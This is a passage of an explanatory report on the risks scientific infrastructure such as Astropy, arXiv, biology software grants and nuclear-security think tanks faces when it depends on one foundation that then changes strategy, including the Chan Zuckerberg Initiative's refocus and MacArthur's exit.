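# Dependence on a single science funder and the risk of sudden changes of strategy

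## What does it mean for scientific infrastructure to depend on one foundation?

Shared infrastructure is the tools, data, venues and services that many research groups use but none of them owns or fully pays for, such as a software library, a database, a server where authors post papers before peer review, or a summer school. Often one donor, the main funder, pays for most of the upkeep. A donor's funder share is the fraction of the yearly budget it provides. The risk is a strategy shift, a change in the funder's priorities, leadership, method or spending level that alters what it will pay for.

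### Who pays for Astropy

Astropy is a free library of Python code that converts between systems of sky coordinates, keeps track of physical units and reads the file formats that telescopes produce. Volunteers founded it in 2011. One of them, then a graduate student, had earlier counted fourteen Python packages that did coordinate conversions. Muna, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *The Astropy Problem*, reported that most astronomers used the library, that every NASA mission pipeline from Hubble onward relied on it, and that almost nobody had ever earned a salary for writing it. They estimated from the number of lines of code that it would have cost $8.5 million to develop, or $1.7 million a year, at $150,000 per developer per year including overheads. Line counts are a crude guide to cost, though this estimate leaves out documentation and user support.

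Astropy received its first large sum in 2019, when the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave it about $900,000 over three years. Part of the purpose was to keep core team members who might otherwise leave, according to NumFOCUS's *Astropy receives 900k grant from Moore Foundation*. (NumFOCUS is a nonprofit that holds and administers money for scientific software projects.) The grant also paid for writing down how the project governs itself, which made Astropy a more plausible applicant for federal money. NASA then awarded it about $600,000, also over three years, and *The Astropy Project* (Price-Whelan, Lim and colleagues, 2022) credits the Moore grant with opening the way.

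The Astropy Project used one foundation's money to try to stop depending on foundations, but by late 2025 its central fund came from NASA alone. In *Astropy Cycle 5 Funding Request Call*, Robitaille (2025) told contributors that the money came from a NASA grant, that they could expect at most $250,000, and that budgets should cover one year because of "funding uncertainties". The previous call had covered two years and encouraged people to plan for three. Requests came to roughly double the money available. *Cycle 5 funding wrap-up & closing thoughts* (Price-Whelan, 2026) reported that the committees eventually allocated $270,041.50 for 2026 and turned down good ideas. At the 2016 rate, that pays for fewer than two full-time developers. In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's science directorate by 47%, according to *Policy Update (8 April 2026)* (Hamill, 2026), though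 such a request is not law.

Besides its central fund, Astropy depends on other employers that pay some of its maintainers. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates Hubble's science programme, has consistently employed 50–60% of the software engineers who contribute. Price-Whelan works for the Simons Foundation, at its in-house Flatiron Institute. These salaries don't appear in a grant budget, but losing a few of them could hurt more than losing a grant, since Price-Whelan and colleagues found that 44 people made 90% of the changes to the core code between 2018 and 2021.

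arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, has a broader base and still ran short. It cost about $6.7 million to run in fiscal 2025. More than 270 organisations pay membership fees of up to $10,000 a year, Science reported, which at the ceiling comes to about two-fifths of the cost. Cornell University covered a $297,000 deficit and gave another $819,000 in kind, until it decided that it could not go on covering deficits. arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit in July 2026. The Simons Foundation, which has supported it since 2011, has committed money for at least five more years, according to Physics Today (2026), and together with Cornell it appointed the new organisation's first board. That is unusually long notice. It also gives a funder a hand in governing the thing it funds.

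### How much of American research philanthropy pays for

American research as a whole does not depend on foundations. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy provided $27.0 billion for basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, or 21% of the total. The federal government provided $63.3 billion, or half.

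Heidi Ledford cited a lower figure from the same Alliance, $25 billion or "about 11% of total research funding", in an October 2026 *Nature* article that Portside republished as *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science* (2026). The 11% implies a total of around $227 billion, which the article does not define. That total cannot be all American research and development, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates at $993 billion for 2024; $25 billion is 2.5% of that.

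The 21% has a clear base but includes "legacy philanthropy", which *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defines as the yield from endowments. *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*, in Physics Today, reports that in 2023 about 15% came directly from foundations and nonprofits, and endowment income brought the total to about 21%. The 15% is the better measure of dependence, since a foundation that changes its mind cannot take back a university's endowment.

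Infrastructure funding differs greatly from these averages. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, made 193 grants worth $51.8 million over five years to maintain and develop software used in the life sciences. Its report *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* describes this as the largest such programme to its authors' knowledge. So about $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the $115 billion total, was enough to lead the field. Slashdot's *Preprint Sites bioRxiv and medRxiv Launch New Era of Independence* reports that the initiative is also the main financial backer of bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine.

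### Why one funder comes to dominate

Scientific infrastructure can come to depend on one foundation partly because its users benefit whether or not they pay. Muna and colleagues collected the explanations that institutions gave for not supporting the Astropy software. NASA employees said they had to charge every dollar to a particular mission. Universities said their job was education, observatories said theirs was to run telescopes, and sky surveys said they had promised their sponsors data. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they leave nobody paying for the software. Muna and colleagues also heard, second-hand, that a senior reviewer for the National Science Foundation (NSF) had remarked that people kept writing software even though the agency had not funded it for years.

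Public grants also fit maintenance badly. An agency usually pays for a defined piece of work over a fixed term, whereas a software library needs someone to fix bugs indefinitely. *Digital Infrastructure in Astrophysics* (2020) says that innovative research is often easier to fund than maintenance and community support. *Petabytes to Science* (2019) similarly complains that the NSF's software programmes often favoured developing specific applications into tools for several disciplines. One exception is NASA, which has awarded $15.6 million to 15 projects for maintaining open-source tools. These awards help, but they also end, and the call drew almost twice as many proposals as the previous one, which suggests that much of the demand goes unmet.

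The remaining part concerns what donors do when they see each other coming. Suppose a project can use a sum T, and a large donor has promised to top it up to T. If everyone else together gives g, the large donor gives T − g, and the project receives

g + (T − g) = T

whatever g is. A smaller donor's gift then makes no difference to the project. It only saves the large donor some money.

The charity evaluator GiveWell faced this problem in practice, as *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes. It advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which was about to give more to GiveWell's recommended charities than all individual donors combined. One individual donor told GiveWell in advance about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million.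 If GiveWell had acted fully on the information, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million instead of the $7.3 million it would have received if the donor had kept quiet. GiveWell split the difference at $6.8 million, and had Good Ventures announce its grants before the main giving season so that nobody could wait for it to fill the gap.

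An economist told Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which then advised Good Ventures, that a large donor who fills whatever gap remains gives others a reason not to give. In *GiveWell*, a critical series on the organisation, Hoffman lists independence among its reasons for caution, since charities that rely almost entirely on one donor cannot decide freely.

It is unclear how far this applies to scientific software. GiveWell's donors read the same research and could see the same targets, which funders of a Python library mostly can't do. In Astropy's case, the Moore grant had the opposite effect and brought in NASA. The most likely explanation is that a first grant attracts other funders when it pays for something they require, such as formal governance, and deters them when it seems to have solved the problem.

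### Who decides inside a foundation

A board of directors or trustees governs an American private foundation. It hires the president and gives final approval to the budget. The president hires programme staff, who look for projects, negotiate terms and write recommendations. Practice varies, but staff or the president can often approve small grants, while large ones go to the board. The board can overrule the president, who can overrule the staff, but the staff tend to know more about the projects. A programme officer may be the only person at the foundation who understands why a file-format library matters, and when that officer leaves, the project can lose its support without anyone having decided against it.

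A living donor can have more power over a foundation than its bylaws provide. Such donors commonly sit on the board, choose the other members and add new money every year from a personal fortune, so a board that outvotes the donor may lose the next contribution. An endowed foundation without a living donor has its own capital and a board that usually picks its own successors. US law requires it, like most private foundations, to spend at least roughly 5% of its assets a year. It tends to change strategy more slowly, through reviews and new presidents, but no single person can quickly reverse a bad decision either. A foundation can move from the first situation to the second when its donors die. Gordon and Betty Moore were both alive when their foundation funded Astropy, and both died in 2023.

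The scientists who use the infrastructure don't get a vote in either case. "In philanthropy, no one gets elected," the political scientist Rob Reich told Ledford.

It also matters whether the foundation makes a grant or runs the programme itself. A grant gives a sum for a set term to an outside organisation with its own staff, who can look for other money before the term ends. The funder's own employees run an in-house programme and can plan without reapplying every three years, so it may be steadier while the funder stays interested. If the funder loses interest, no separate organisation can take the work elsewhere. A funder that moves its money in-house can also leave grantees without support while its total spending on science rises.

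### Four ways support can change

The most common change is in the funder's priorities, when the same people with the same money decide that something else matters more. Recipients usually find out at renewal, so they have whatever time remains on the current grant, perhaps months or a couple of years. A considerate funder adds an exit grant, a final payment meant to give recipients time to find other money or close in an orderly way.

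A foundation president's retirement date is public, and new leaders often review programs before cutting them. Staff at a funded project may therefore know for a year that something could happen without knowing what.

Spending can also fall without anyone changing their mind. American giving reached $617 billion in 2025, helped by a strong stock market. *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (Childress, 2026) quotes the researcher Jon Bergdoll, who expects unpredictable markets to make giving unpredictable too. If a donor's fortune is in one company, anyone can watch the share price, but it won't show which grants would be cut first. The opposite extreme is a spend-down, a plan to give away the whole fortune by a set date. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that he would donate about $200 billion over two decades, which gives recipients longer notice than most grants do.

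The donor may become insolvent without useful warning. Insolvency can also affect grants already paid, because the people recovering money for creditors in a bankruptcy may issue a clawback, a legal demand that a recipient return money it has received. The demand may cover the savings that would have sustained a project through any of the other changes.

How much warning a project needs before it loses a funder depends on its runway, which is how long it can operate on its reserves and remaining income. With reserves S, yearly costs C and remaining yearly income I, the runway is S / (C − I) years. A project that costs $1 million a year, has $350,000 saved and loses a funder that covered 70% of its costs can last six months. If finding a replacement takes a year, the project needs at least six months' notice before the funding ends.

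The effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared funder shares, measures this exposure better than a count of donors. Four donors who give equally count as four, but if one gives 70% and the others give 10% each, they count as 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9. Astropy's central fund, which relies on its NASA grant, counts as having one funder.

### What alignment researchers share

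AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and to detect when they do not. Their shared infrastructure includes forums, training programmes and offices as well as software. They publish and argue on two connected web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many enter the field through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors, and small groups share offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. They test models with evaluation tools such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote and gives away, and study models' inner workings with open research software such as TransformerLens. The British government pays for Inspect. For the rest, a few donors supply most of the philanthropic money. Because the field is small, one donor can be the main funder of a forum, a training programme and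 an office, and a change in that donor's strategy would then affect all three.

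## What happened to open science tools when the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative refocused?

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative last took applications for its open source software grants in the autumn of 2023, and nobody announced that they had ended. Two years later, its founders announced that most of their giving would go to Biohub, their own network of research institutes. That announcement made the news, but the end of applications mattered more to the people who maintain scientific software outside the initiative.

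### How the initiative narrowed its focus

Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded the initiative in 2015 with a brief that covered science, schools, local charities and immigration reform. Its education work was the first to shrink. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Recent Layoffs Raise Questions About the Future of Education Funding at CZI*, the initiative laid off 48 people in the second week of August 2023, or 30% of its education team by one insider's count, and told staff that it would phase out grants for education policy. In *The Future of Our Work in Education*, Sandra Liu Huang (2023), who ran the education work, publicly presented the change as a move towards software products for teachers and did not mention the layoffs.

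Gradient Learning had the most to lose of any recipient. This nonprofit runs Summit Learning, a school programme where pupils spend part of the week on online lessons at their own pace. It received $125 million from the initiative between 2019 and 2022, according to Barnum's *Mark Zuckerberg tried to revolutionize American education with technology*. The initiative had also built the programme's software platform, and Huang now planned to move the platform's core features to another provider's over the following year. Gradient told its supporters that it still had a firm commitment from the initiative.

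It's hard to call this cut a mistake. A quarter of the schools that started the programme had dropped it by 2018–19, and Summit had declined to take part in a study that Harvard researchers designed. A foundation should be able to stop funding something that isn't working. The software grants are a harder case, because the initiative's own assessment of them was very positive.

On 18 February 2025 Marc Malandro, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's chief operating officer, emailed staff a message that the initiative also published as *Refining Our Focus* (2025). Malandro wrote that the leadership had decided a few years earlier to wind down the initiative's social advocacy, that it would honour the few multi-year grants still running, and that it was closing its diversity team, whose three members had moved to other jobs. He said the "vast majority" of its resources already went to building Biohubs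 and supporting research teams. He did not mention open source software.

Zuckerberg and Chan went further on 6 November 2025, when *An update from our founders* called Biohub "our primary philanthropic effort" and reduced the initiative's role to "infrastructure and support". Biohub took over EvolutionaryScale, a laboratory that builds AI models for biology. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) reported that all 50 of the laboratory's employees would join Biohub.

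Job cuts followed within three months. A spokesperson confirmed about 70, roughly 8% of the workforce, according to *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs* (Lake, 2026). State records list 71, with notice given on 28 January 2026 and departures on 30 March, according to *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative to cut dozens of its tech employees* (Redwood City Pulse, 2026). Most of the cuts were to software engineers, AI engineers and data scientists, although the city's economic development manager had expected them to be in social work. The initiative was also advertising for data scientists and computational biologists in New York at the time. It makes tools that outside scientists use, and some of the 71 may have built them, but neither report identifies what they worked on.

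Two smaller services also ended that winter. From July 2024 to the end of 2025, the initiative sponsored regular online calls where current and former grantees discussed how to run software projects, according to Biohub's *Open Science Community Calls*. Biohub closed its Open Science Program Office in February 2026, according to the *Governance* page of the office's website. The website remains online but is no longer updated. By then the office mainly served Biohub's own researchers, so outsiders probably lost more when the calls stopped.

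### Six rounds of software grants

The initiative's programme for outside maintainers, Essential Open Source Software for Science, began in 2019. It made two-year grants of $100,000 to $400,000 to maintain software that biologists already relied on. Recipients could hire a developer or a technical writer, pay for cloud computing or hold a workshop. The funded software included NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries widely used in science to handle numbers and tables, and more specialised tools such as Seurat, which analyses data from single cells.

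Published accounts differ on how large the programme was. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative counted 193 grants in five cycles in its impact report of July 2024, but spread the 193 over six cycles in *How open source software is transforming biomedicine*, a summary of the same report. Strasser and Hertweck (2024) gave slightly higher figures in *Five years of supporting open source software*, a talk at the initiative's annual meeting for grantees. Renaissance Philanthropy gave the highest total in *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026), the press release for the successor fund.

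| Source | Rounds | Grants | Software projects | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, full report | 5 | 193 | not given | $51.8 million |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, summary | 6 | 193 | not given | not given |
| Strasser and Hertweck | 6 | 195 | 233 | $53 million |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | 6 | not given | over 230 | $58 million |

Counting grants and software projects separately resolves most of the disagreement, because one grant could cover several projects and a popular project could receive more than one grant. 3D Slicer, which displays medical scans, received at least three.

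The "five cycles" in the report's title must be a mistake, or must mean five years. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's public list of *Essential Open Source Software for Science* awards has 195 entries, at least 14 of them from the sixth round. The first five rounds therefore account for at most 181, so the report's 193 awards must include most of the sixth round.

The two funding totals, $53 million and $58 million, are harder to reconcile. The larger may include contributions from Wellcome in Britain and Kavli in the United States, two other foundations that helped to pay for the sixth round. But a difference of $5 million would take at least 13 grants at the $400,000 ceiling, and The Kavli Foundation's *Empowering Neuroscience through Open-Source Software* (2024) announced only two, so Wellcome would have had to pay for the rest. Late additions to existing grants could also explain the difference.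 By either total, the programme cost roughly $10 million a year.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's open source software grants stopped when they were near their largest. The first three rounds were worth between $3 million and $5 million each. The initiative's *CZI Awards $4.7 Million for Open Source Software and Organizations* gives a running total of $11.8 million after those rounds, and its *CZI Awards $16 Million for Foundational Open Source Software Tools* gives just over $28 million after the fourth. Subtracting the $28 million from the final totals leaves $25–30 million for the last two rounds, or $12–15 million each.

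The last call for applications also gave recipients reason to expect more funding. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science (Cycle 6)* (2023) encouraged projects from all five earlier rounds to apply again and continue their work. Wellcome and Kavli took part as equal partners. Applicants filled in one form, and all three funders considered it and then decided among themselves who would pay for what. The initiative had found a way to share the cost just before it stopped issuing calls. In 2024, maintainers could only wait to learn whether there would be a seventh round. As late as July 2026, the initiative's web page for the programme still described it in the present tense.

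In a 2024 survey that Strasser and Hertweck presented, 95% of respondents called the programme very or extremely important to their project's success, and 85% said the same about its support for their main maintainers. Some flattery is likely, because grantees were answering their funder. At the same meeting, the speakers told grantees, "Our ability to fund you is only as strong as the stories you share." Still, 85% is a large share, and it is consistent with the grants often paying salaries. The sixth round's grants were only starting when the survey was done, so it does not show how many of those people kept their jobs.

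### Thirty-one months without a call

First-stage applications for the sixth round closed on 17 October 2023, and maintainers could not apply again until the Open Source for Science Fund began accepting applications on 11 May 2026. Almost 25 months of that nearly 31-month gap had passed before the founders published their letter.

Some projects had a shorter break in payments. Sixth-round grants were due to start in June 2024 at the earliest and lasted two years, so the first would have ended around late May 2026. The new fund announced its first awards on 30 November. A project that had one of those first sixth-round grants and then won a new award had to cover about six months from savings or other income, plus the time the new money took to arrive. Projects whose last grant came from an earlier round waited longer, and most applicants to the new fund did not win an award.

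Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for donors, hosts the new fund. Biohub and Wellcome contributed the first $20 million. The people who had run the old programme designed the new one, and Dario Taraborelli directs it. This is a good outcome for a strategy shift, because the staff who understand the field usually scatter when a foundation drops a programme. Here, at least some of them took their knowledge to a new institution with the old funder's help.

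However, the first round provided only half as much money per year as the old programme had on average. Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 18 grants worth $10.1 million over two years, or about $5 million a year. The average grant was larger, at about $560,000 compared with $270,000 before. Eight of the grants, worth $7.6 million in total, went to widely used libraries or groups of related tools.

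Applicants from 33 countries sent 423 letters of intent, naming more than a thousand pieces of software. The fund chose 18, or about 4% of the letters. It puts the share at about 10% of "the full application pool", which presumably counts only applicants invited to submit a full proposal. A letter of intent takes little work, so the number of serious candidates was surely lower than 423. But the fund said that many strong proposals did not fit within its budget and that it was looking for other donors to fund some of them.

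At least twelve of the programs that will benefit had received money under the old scheme, including scikit-learn, Galaxy, Fiji, Seurat and 3D Slicer. For these projects, the episode looks in hindsight like a long delay. They also had to meet a new criterion, since reviewers scored each proposal partly on its importance for "data-intensive and AI-driven research". Many of the winning teams promise to make their software work reliably with AI agents or run efficiently on current hardware. Biologists may well need this in 2026, but it is not quite the same as paying someone to answer bug reports, and maintainers who mainly need help with those now have to describe their work differently.

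The fund's dependence on a single donor is only partly known, because the donors have not said how they split the $20 million. If Biohub and Wellcome gave half each, the effective number of funders is two. If Biohub gave 80%, it is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. The Office of Data Science Strategy at the US National Institutes of Health joined as a "fund supporter" in October 2026, but Open Source for Science Fund (2026) gives no sum and describes the partnership as studying needs and sharing what both sides learn. The Kavli Foundation and the Research Software Alliance also gave unspecified support.

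After the first awards, just under $10 million of the opening money remains before running costs, enough for one more round of the same size. In the launch announcement, Patricia Brennan of Biohub said she hoped the fund would become "a lasting, shared foundation for science", while Tom Kalil, who heads Renaissance Philanthropy, described the organization's funds as "time-bound". The fund can be both lasting and time-bound only if new donors arrive fairly soon.

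### 2i2c and the preprint servers

2i2c, a nonprofit that runs cloud computing services for research and teaching built on the open source Jupyter software, owes its existence largely to the initiative. In a post thanking the initiative, 2i2c (2025) said that a 2020 seed grant was its main source of money for its first three years. The grant paid for the organisation itself, including its first two hires, whereas most funders would have asked for a particular piece of software. The initiative had also funded one of those hires in an earlier post at JupyterHub. In 2022, it gave 2i2c and five other organisations a joint grant for computing and training in Latin America and Africa.

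In 2024, the initiative gave 2i2c what the organisation calls a bridge funding gift. Together with money from another donor, The Navigation Fund, it gave 2i2c about two years to refine its services and work out how to support itself. 2i2c had been developing a membership model in which the communities that use its services help to pay for them. The initiative may not have intended the gift as an exit grant, but it served as one. It arrived while 2i2c was still operating and left the organisation free to plan, and two years is four times the runway in the worked example above.

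2i2c's account is about as favourable as a recipient's could be, and there are reasons to discount it a little. 2i2c co-founders Chris Holdgraf and Fernando Pérez wrote it as a thank-you note during the initiative's 2025 grantee meeting, before the founders' letter, and such notes don't generally describe work that the recipients had to drop. Pérez also now sits on the new fund's scientific advisory board. Still, the sequence of grants is a matter of fact, and it shows that the funder gave a dependent organisation time to change. PsychoPy, which runs psychology experiments, had a similar experience. According to Strasser and Hertweck, its grant supported it until it could live on its own revenue.

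Unlike these two organisations, a library such as NumPy has little to sell, because anyone can download it without becoming a member. Two years of planning would help such a project much less, because it would still need another grant.

In March 2025 the initiative and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, moved the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv into a new nonprofit, openRxiv. The laboratory had run both servers, and the initiative had supported bioRxiv since 2017 and medRxiv since its launch in 2019. By the time of the move, the servers held more than 325,000 papers and had over 11 million readers a month. The initiative provided new funding for a governing structure and newer technology, and Scott Fraser, its vice president for science grant programmes, became chairman of openRxiv's board.

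In the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Introducing openRxiv*, Fraser said that openRxiv should come to belong to scientists in general rather than to the two institutions that set it up. A separate nonprofit can raise money from other foundations and universities that might hesitate to subsidise a Zuckerberg programme. It also has its own staff and can outlive its founder's interest. Its weak point is money, since the announcement gave no amount or end date and outsiders cannot calculate how long the funding will last. The Simons Foundation, by comparison, publicly committed to supporting arXiv for at least five years.

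Fraser's position also makes it less clear how independent openRxiv is. If the initiative wanted to reduce its support, openRxiv's chairman would be an officer of the organisation making the cut. That could be useful, since openRxiv would probably learn of the cut early, but it could also make it awkward for the board to seek rival sponsors. Nothing suggests that either has happened, and the servers appear to have kept running as before.

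### Did the initiative withdraw from science?

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative planned to increase its total science spending when it refocused. Its founders had given $4 billion to basic science since 2016 and planned to double that over the next decade, with an operating budget of about $1 billion a year, according to AP's *Zuckerberg, Chan shift bulk of philanthropy to science* (2025). "Double" could mean another $4 billion, which would be no increase, but the $1 billion budget makes $8 billion the more natural reading. That is $800 million a year, up from about $400 million. The $4 billion excludes the cost of running a large computer cluster, which may explain why the annual budget is higher than $800 million. The journal Science also reported a promised expansion in *Biomedical philanthropy promises dramatic expansion and AI focus* (2025).

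At about $10 million a year, the software grants would have taken up 1% of the new budget, so the initiative could easily have afforded a seventh round. Neither Malandro nor the founders explained why there wasn't one. The most likely reason is that the programme no longer matched the initiative's wish to build things with its own scientists and engineers. Biohub's *Join us in our mission* describes its main legal entity as a medical research organisation, an American tax category for charities that mainly conduct research themselves.

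Zuckerberg told AP that he and Chan chose the in-house model after looking at how others fund science. They concluded that they could do the most good by developing tools, through projects of 10 to 15 years that end in something "scientists everywhere could use". In their letter, they add that AI may now bring cures much sooner than they had expected. Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* promises a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, by 2028. There is a serious case for the in-house model, because nobody could assemble such a cluster from $250,000 grants to university groups, and few public agencies would commit to a single project for 15 years.

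The in-house tools still depend on other people's libraries, though. According to the initiative's own report, the developers of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used six pieces of software that the grants had supported. Biohub's models presumably need many of the same libraries, which gives Biohub a practical reason to keep paying to maintain them through the new fund. But Biohub would also benefit if Wellcome or the American government paid instead, which is the free-rider problem that left Astropy without a sponsor for so long.

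Outside scientists do get something from the new approach. Biohub released three free AI models with its November announcement and has promised to share its data. It has also joined the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health in an effort worth nearly $2 billion to produce data for training biological models. But outside scientists appear to have less money to spend on their own priorities. The initiative has not said how its $1 billion a year is split between work by its own staff and grants to others, so the outside share may have fallen while the outside total held steady or even rose. The loss is clearer for software maintainers, who went 31 months without a call for grant applications and then got a smaller one that their old funder only partly paid for.

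Critics have mostly objected to cuts other than those to open science tools. Axios reported controversy among communities that had benefited from the initiative's earlier projects. It also reported that a free school Chan had opened in East Palo Alto, which offered families health care and counselling, would close in the summer of 2026. Inside Philanthropy, writing about the education layoffs, urged caution when billionaires try to fix social problems that need decades of steady spending. AP reported criticism that the initiative had stopped funding diversity and immigration work just as the Trump administration was attacking both.

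The couple replied that they had been moving towards science for years before the 2024 election. The education cuts and the last software call both date from 2023, which partly supports their account. But Malandro cited the "shifting regulatory and legal landscape" in the email as a reason for closing the diversity team, so politics did play some part in 2025. That decision mattered to software projects too, because in the fourth round the initiative had awarded $4.9 million to 14 proposals for bringing a wider range of people into open source. More than half of the grantees it surveyed said its money had helped them do so. The new fund still aims to get tools to laboratories with few resources, but none of the four goals for its first grants concerns who writes the software.

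## What usually happens when a large foundation changes course?

A foundation that funds a research institution usually does so again the following year. Large exits, such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's retreat from software grants, are rarer and harder to count.

### How often funders stay

The best evidence comes from tax returns, in which American nonprofits other than churches must list the grants they make each year. In *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024) analysed 3.6 million of these returns from 685,397 organisations, covering 2010 to 2019. Where a return lacked the recipient's tax number, they used machine learning to identify the recipient. They kept only the grants to universities and research institutes, of which there were 926,124, worth $208 billion.

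A grant from a funder to a recipient was followed by another one year later in 69% of cases, and two years later in 60%. When the links between funders and recipients were shuffled at random, only 8% repeated. Support was also more likely to continue the longer it had lasted. A funder that had given two years in a row had a better than 80% chance of giving the next year, and among 27,390 relationships that had lasted seven years, the chance was nearly 90%. The typical amount hardly changed over that time, so inflation slowly reduced its value.

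Foundations compare well with the government at keeping their recipients over the long term. The National Science Foundation kept 78% of its recipients after one year, compared with 68% for philanthropic funders. The two were level after two years, and after nine years the philanthropic funders had kept 40% and the National Science Foundation 32%.

A project needs renewal every year, and at a 90% chance each time, the chance of five renewals in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even a long-established recipient therefore has about a 41% chance of missing at least one of the next five years. Some of those misses are only pauses. Shekhtman and colleagues built a model to predict which foundations would support which institutions. Among the foundations that gave Harvard nothing in 2019, they looked at the 100 ranked as its likeliest donors. Of these, 76 had given to Harvard in some other year.

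A bigger problem with applying these figures to a software library or a database is that the study treats a whole university as one recipient. In 2019 alone, 372 foundations gave to Harvard. If one of them dropped a Harvard software group and began funding a Harvard hospital study, the study would count its support as continuing. A three-year grant paid in yearly instalments can also look like two renewals, although the funder decided only once. Only 30–40% of the money universities received was specifically for research. For traditional science funders and research grants, the one-year figure was 64%, and it is probably lower still for a single project.

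More than half of the funders with a single science recipient supported it every year from 2013 to 2019, but funders with a few dozen recipients supported only about 20% of them throughout. Foundations that pay for shared infrastructure mostly have many recipients, but they also tend to make large grants, and larger grants were more stable.

### Why steady ties can hide a large exit

An average across hundreds of thousands of funding ties is little guide to how many of them end at the same time. Ten projects might form the infrastructure of a small field and share a main funder, each with a 10% chance of losing its grant in a given year. If the funder judges each project separately, the chance that all ten lose their grants in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

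Now suppose that each year every project has an 8% chance of losing its grant independently of the others, and the foundation has a 2% chance of closing the whole programme. Any one project still faces a yearly risk of about 10%, and the tax returns would look nearly the same. But the chance of all ten losing their grants at once is now at least 2% a year, or about one in three over twenty years.

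The tax study's average renewal rate also gives every tie equal weight, whatever its size. The top 200 funders, 0.3% of the total, provided 66% of the money. If one of them abandoned a field, the average renewal rate would barely change, but the field could lose a large part of its income. The MacArthur Foundation did roughly this to nuclear security a year after the tax data end.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

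The MacArthur Foundation, an endowed funder in Chicago, put about $460 million into reducing nuclear dangers over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. The money paid for think tanks, university centres, journals and unofficial talks between rival governments. Much like scientific software, these are shared infrastructure, since specialists across the field use them to train, meet and publish.

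In 2014 the MacArthur Foundation's new president, Julia Stasch, took over 18 programmes and began to concentrate its money on a few "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited efforts. By the time she left in 2019, the foundation was winding down 13 areas of work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Nuclear security survived as one of the bets. Its ambitious goal was an agreement, to be negotiated by 2030, that every country would stop making the uranium and plutonium needed for weapons and get rid of its stocks.

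MacArthur hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to check on progress. The consultancy's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* covers 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. The evaluators credited the grantees with making practical policy proposals, keeping diplomatic channels open and contributing to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. But they saw no "clear line of sight" to a stable system of nuclear treaties by 2025 unless the political situation improved and MacArthur changed its strategy.

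MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field altogether, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the board had not simply chosen a more realistic goal. The question is fair, since the evaluation had left room for a revised strategy. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* attributed the exit to the foundation's new leadership. The timing fits, since John Palfrey had succeeded Stasch the year before, but a weak evaluation would have given any president a reason to reconsider.

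Grantees learned of the decision by email in February 2021 and were surprised, even though they had known that Big Bets were temporary. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he wasn't sure anyone he knew in the field had expected it. MacArthur also ended the programme earlier than it had originally planned, so the time limit gave grantees little warning.

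#### How much of the field's money was it?

Estimates of MacArthur's share of nuclear security philanthropy range from under a third to nearly 60%. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts it at 32%, or about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors gave each year. Longview, a philanthropic organisation that later entered the field, cited 54% of $51.9 million in 2018 and 45% of an $81 million field. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* gives nearly 60% for a single year.

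Converting the percentages into dollars explains much of the gap. The 2018 figure implies that MacArthur gave $28 million that year, nearly twice Toma's average for 2014 to 2020. Foundations often record a multi-year grant in the year they award it, so 2018 was probably a peak. The $81 million figure implies that MacArthur gave more than $36 million, which is hard to reconcile with a programme that spent $100.8 million in almost six years, unless the $81 million covers more than one year. About a third is the best estimate of what the field stood to lose each year.

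The loss was also uneven. Toma mapped the grants and found that MacArthur supported some of the field's largest organisations and several that had few other major funders. The field-wide share is a poor guide to how much the organisations with few other funders lost.

#### The closing grants

MacArthur spent about $30 million on closing grants over three years, and ORS Impact evaluated them as well. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) divides most of the money by purpose:

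| Purpose | Recipients | Money | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
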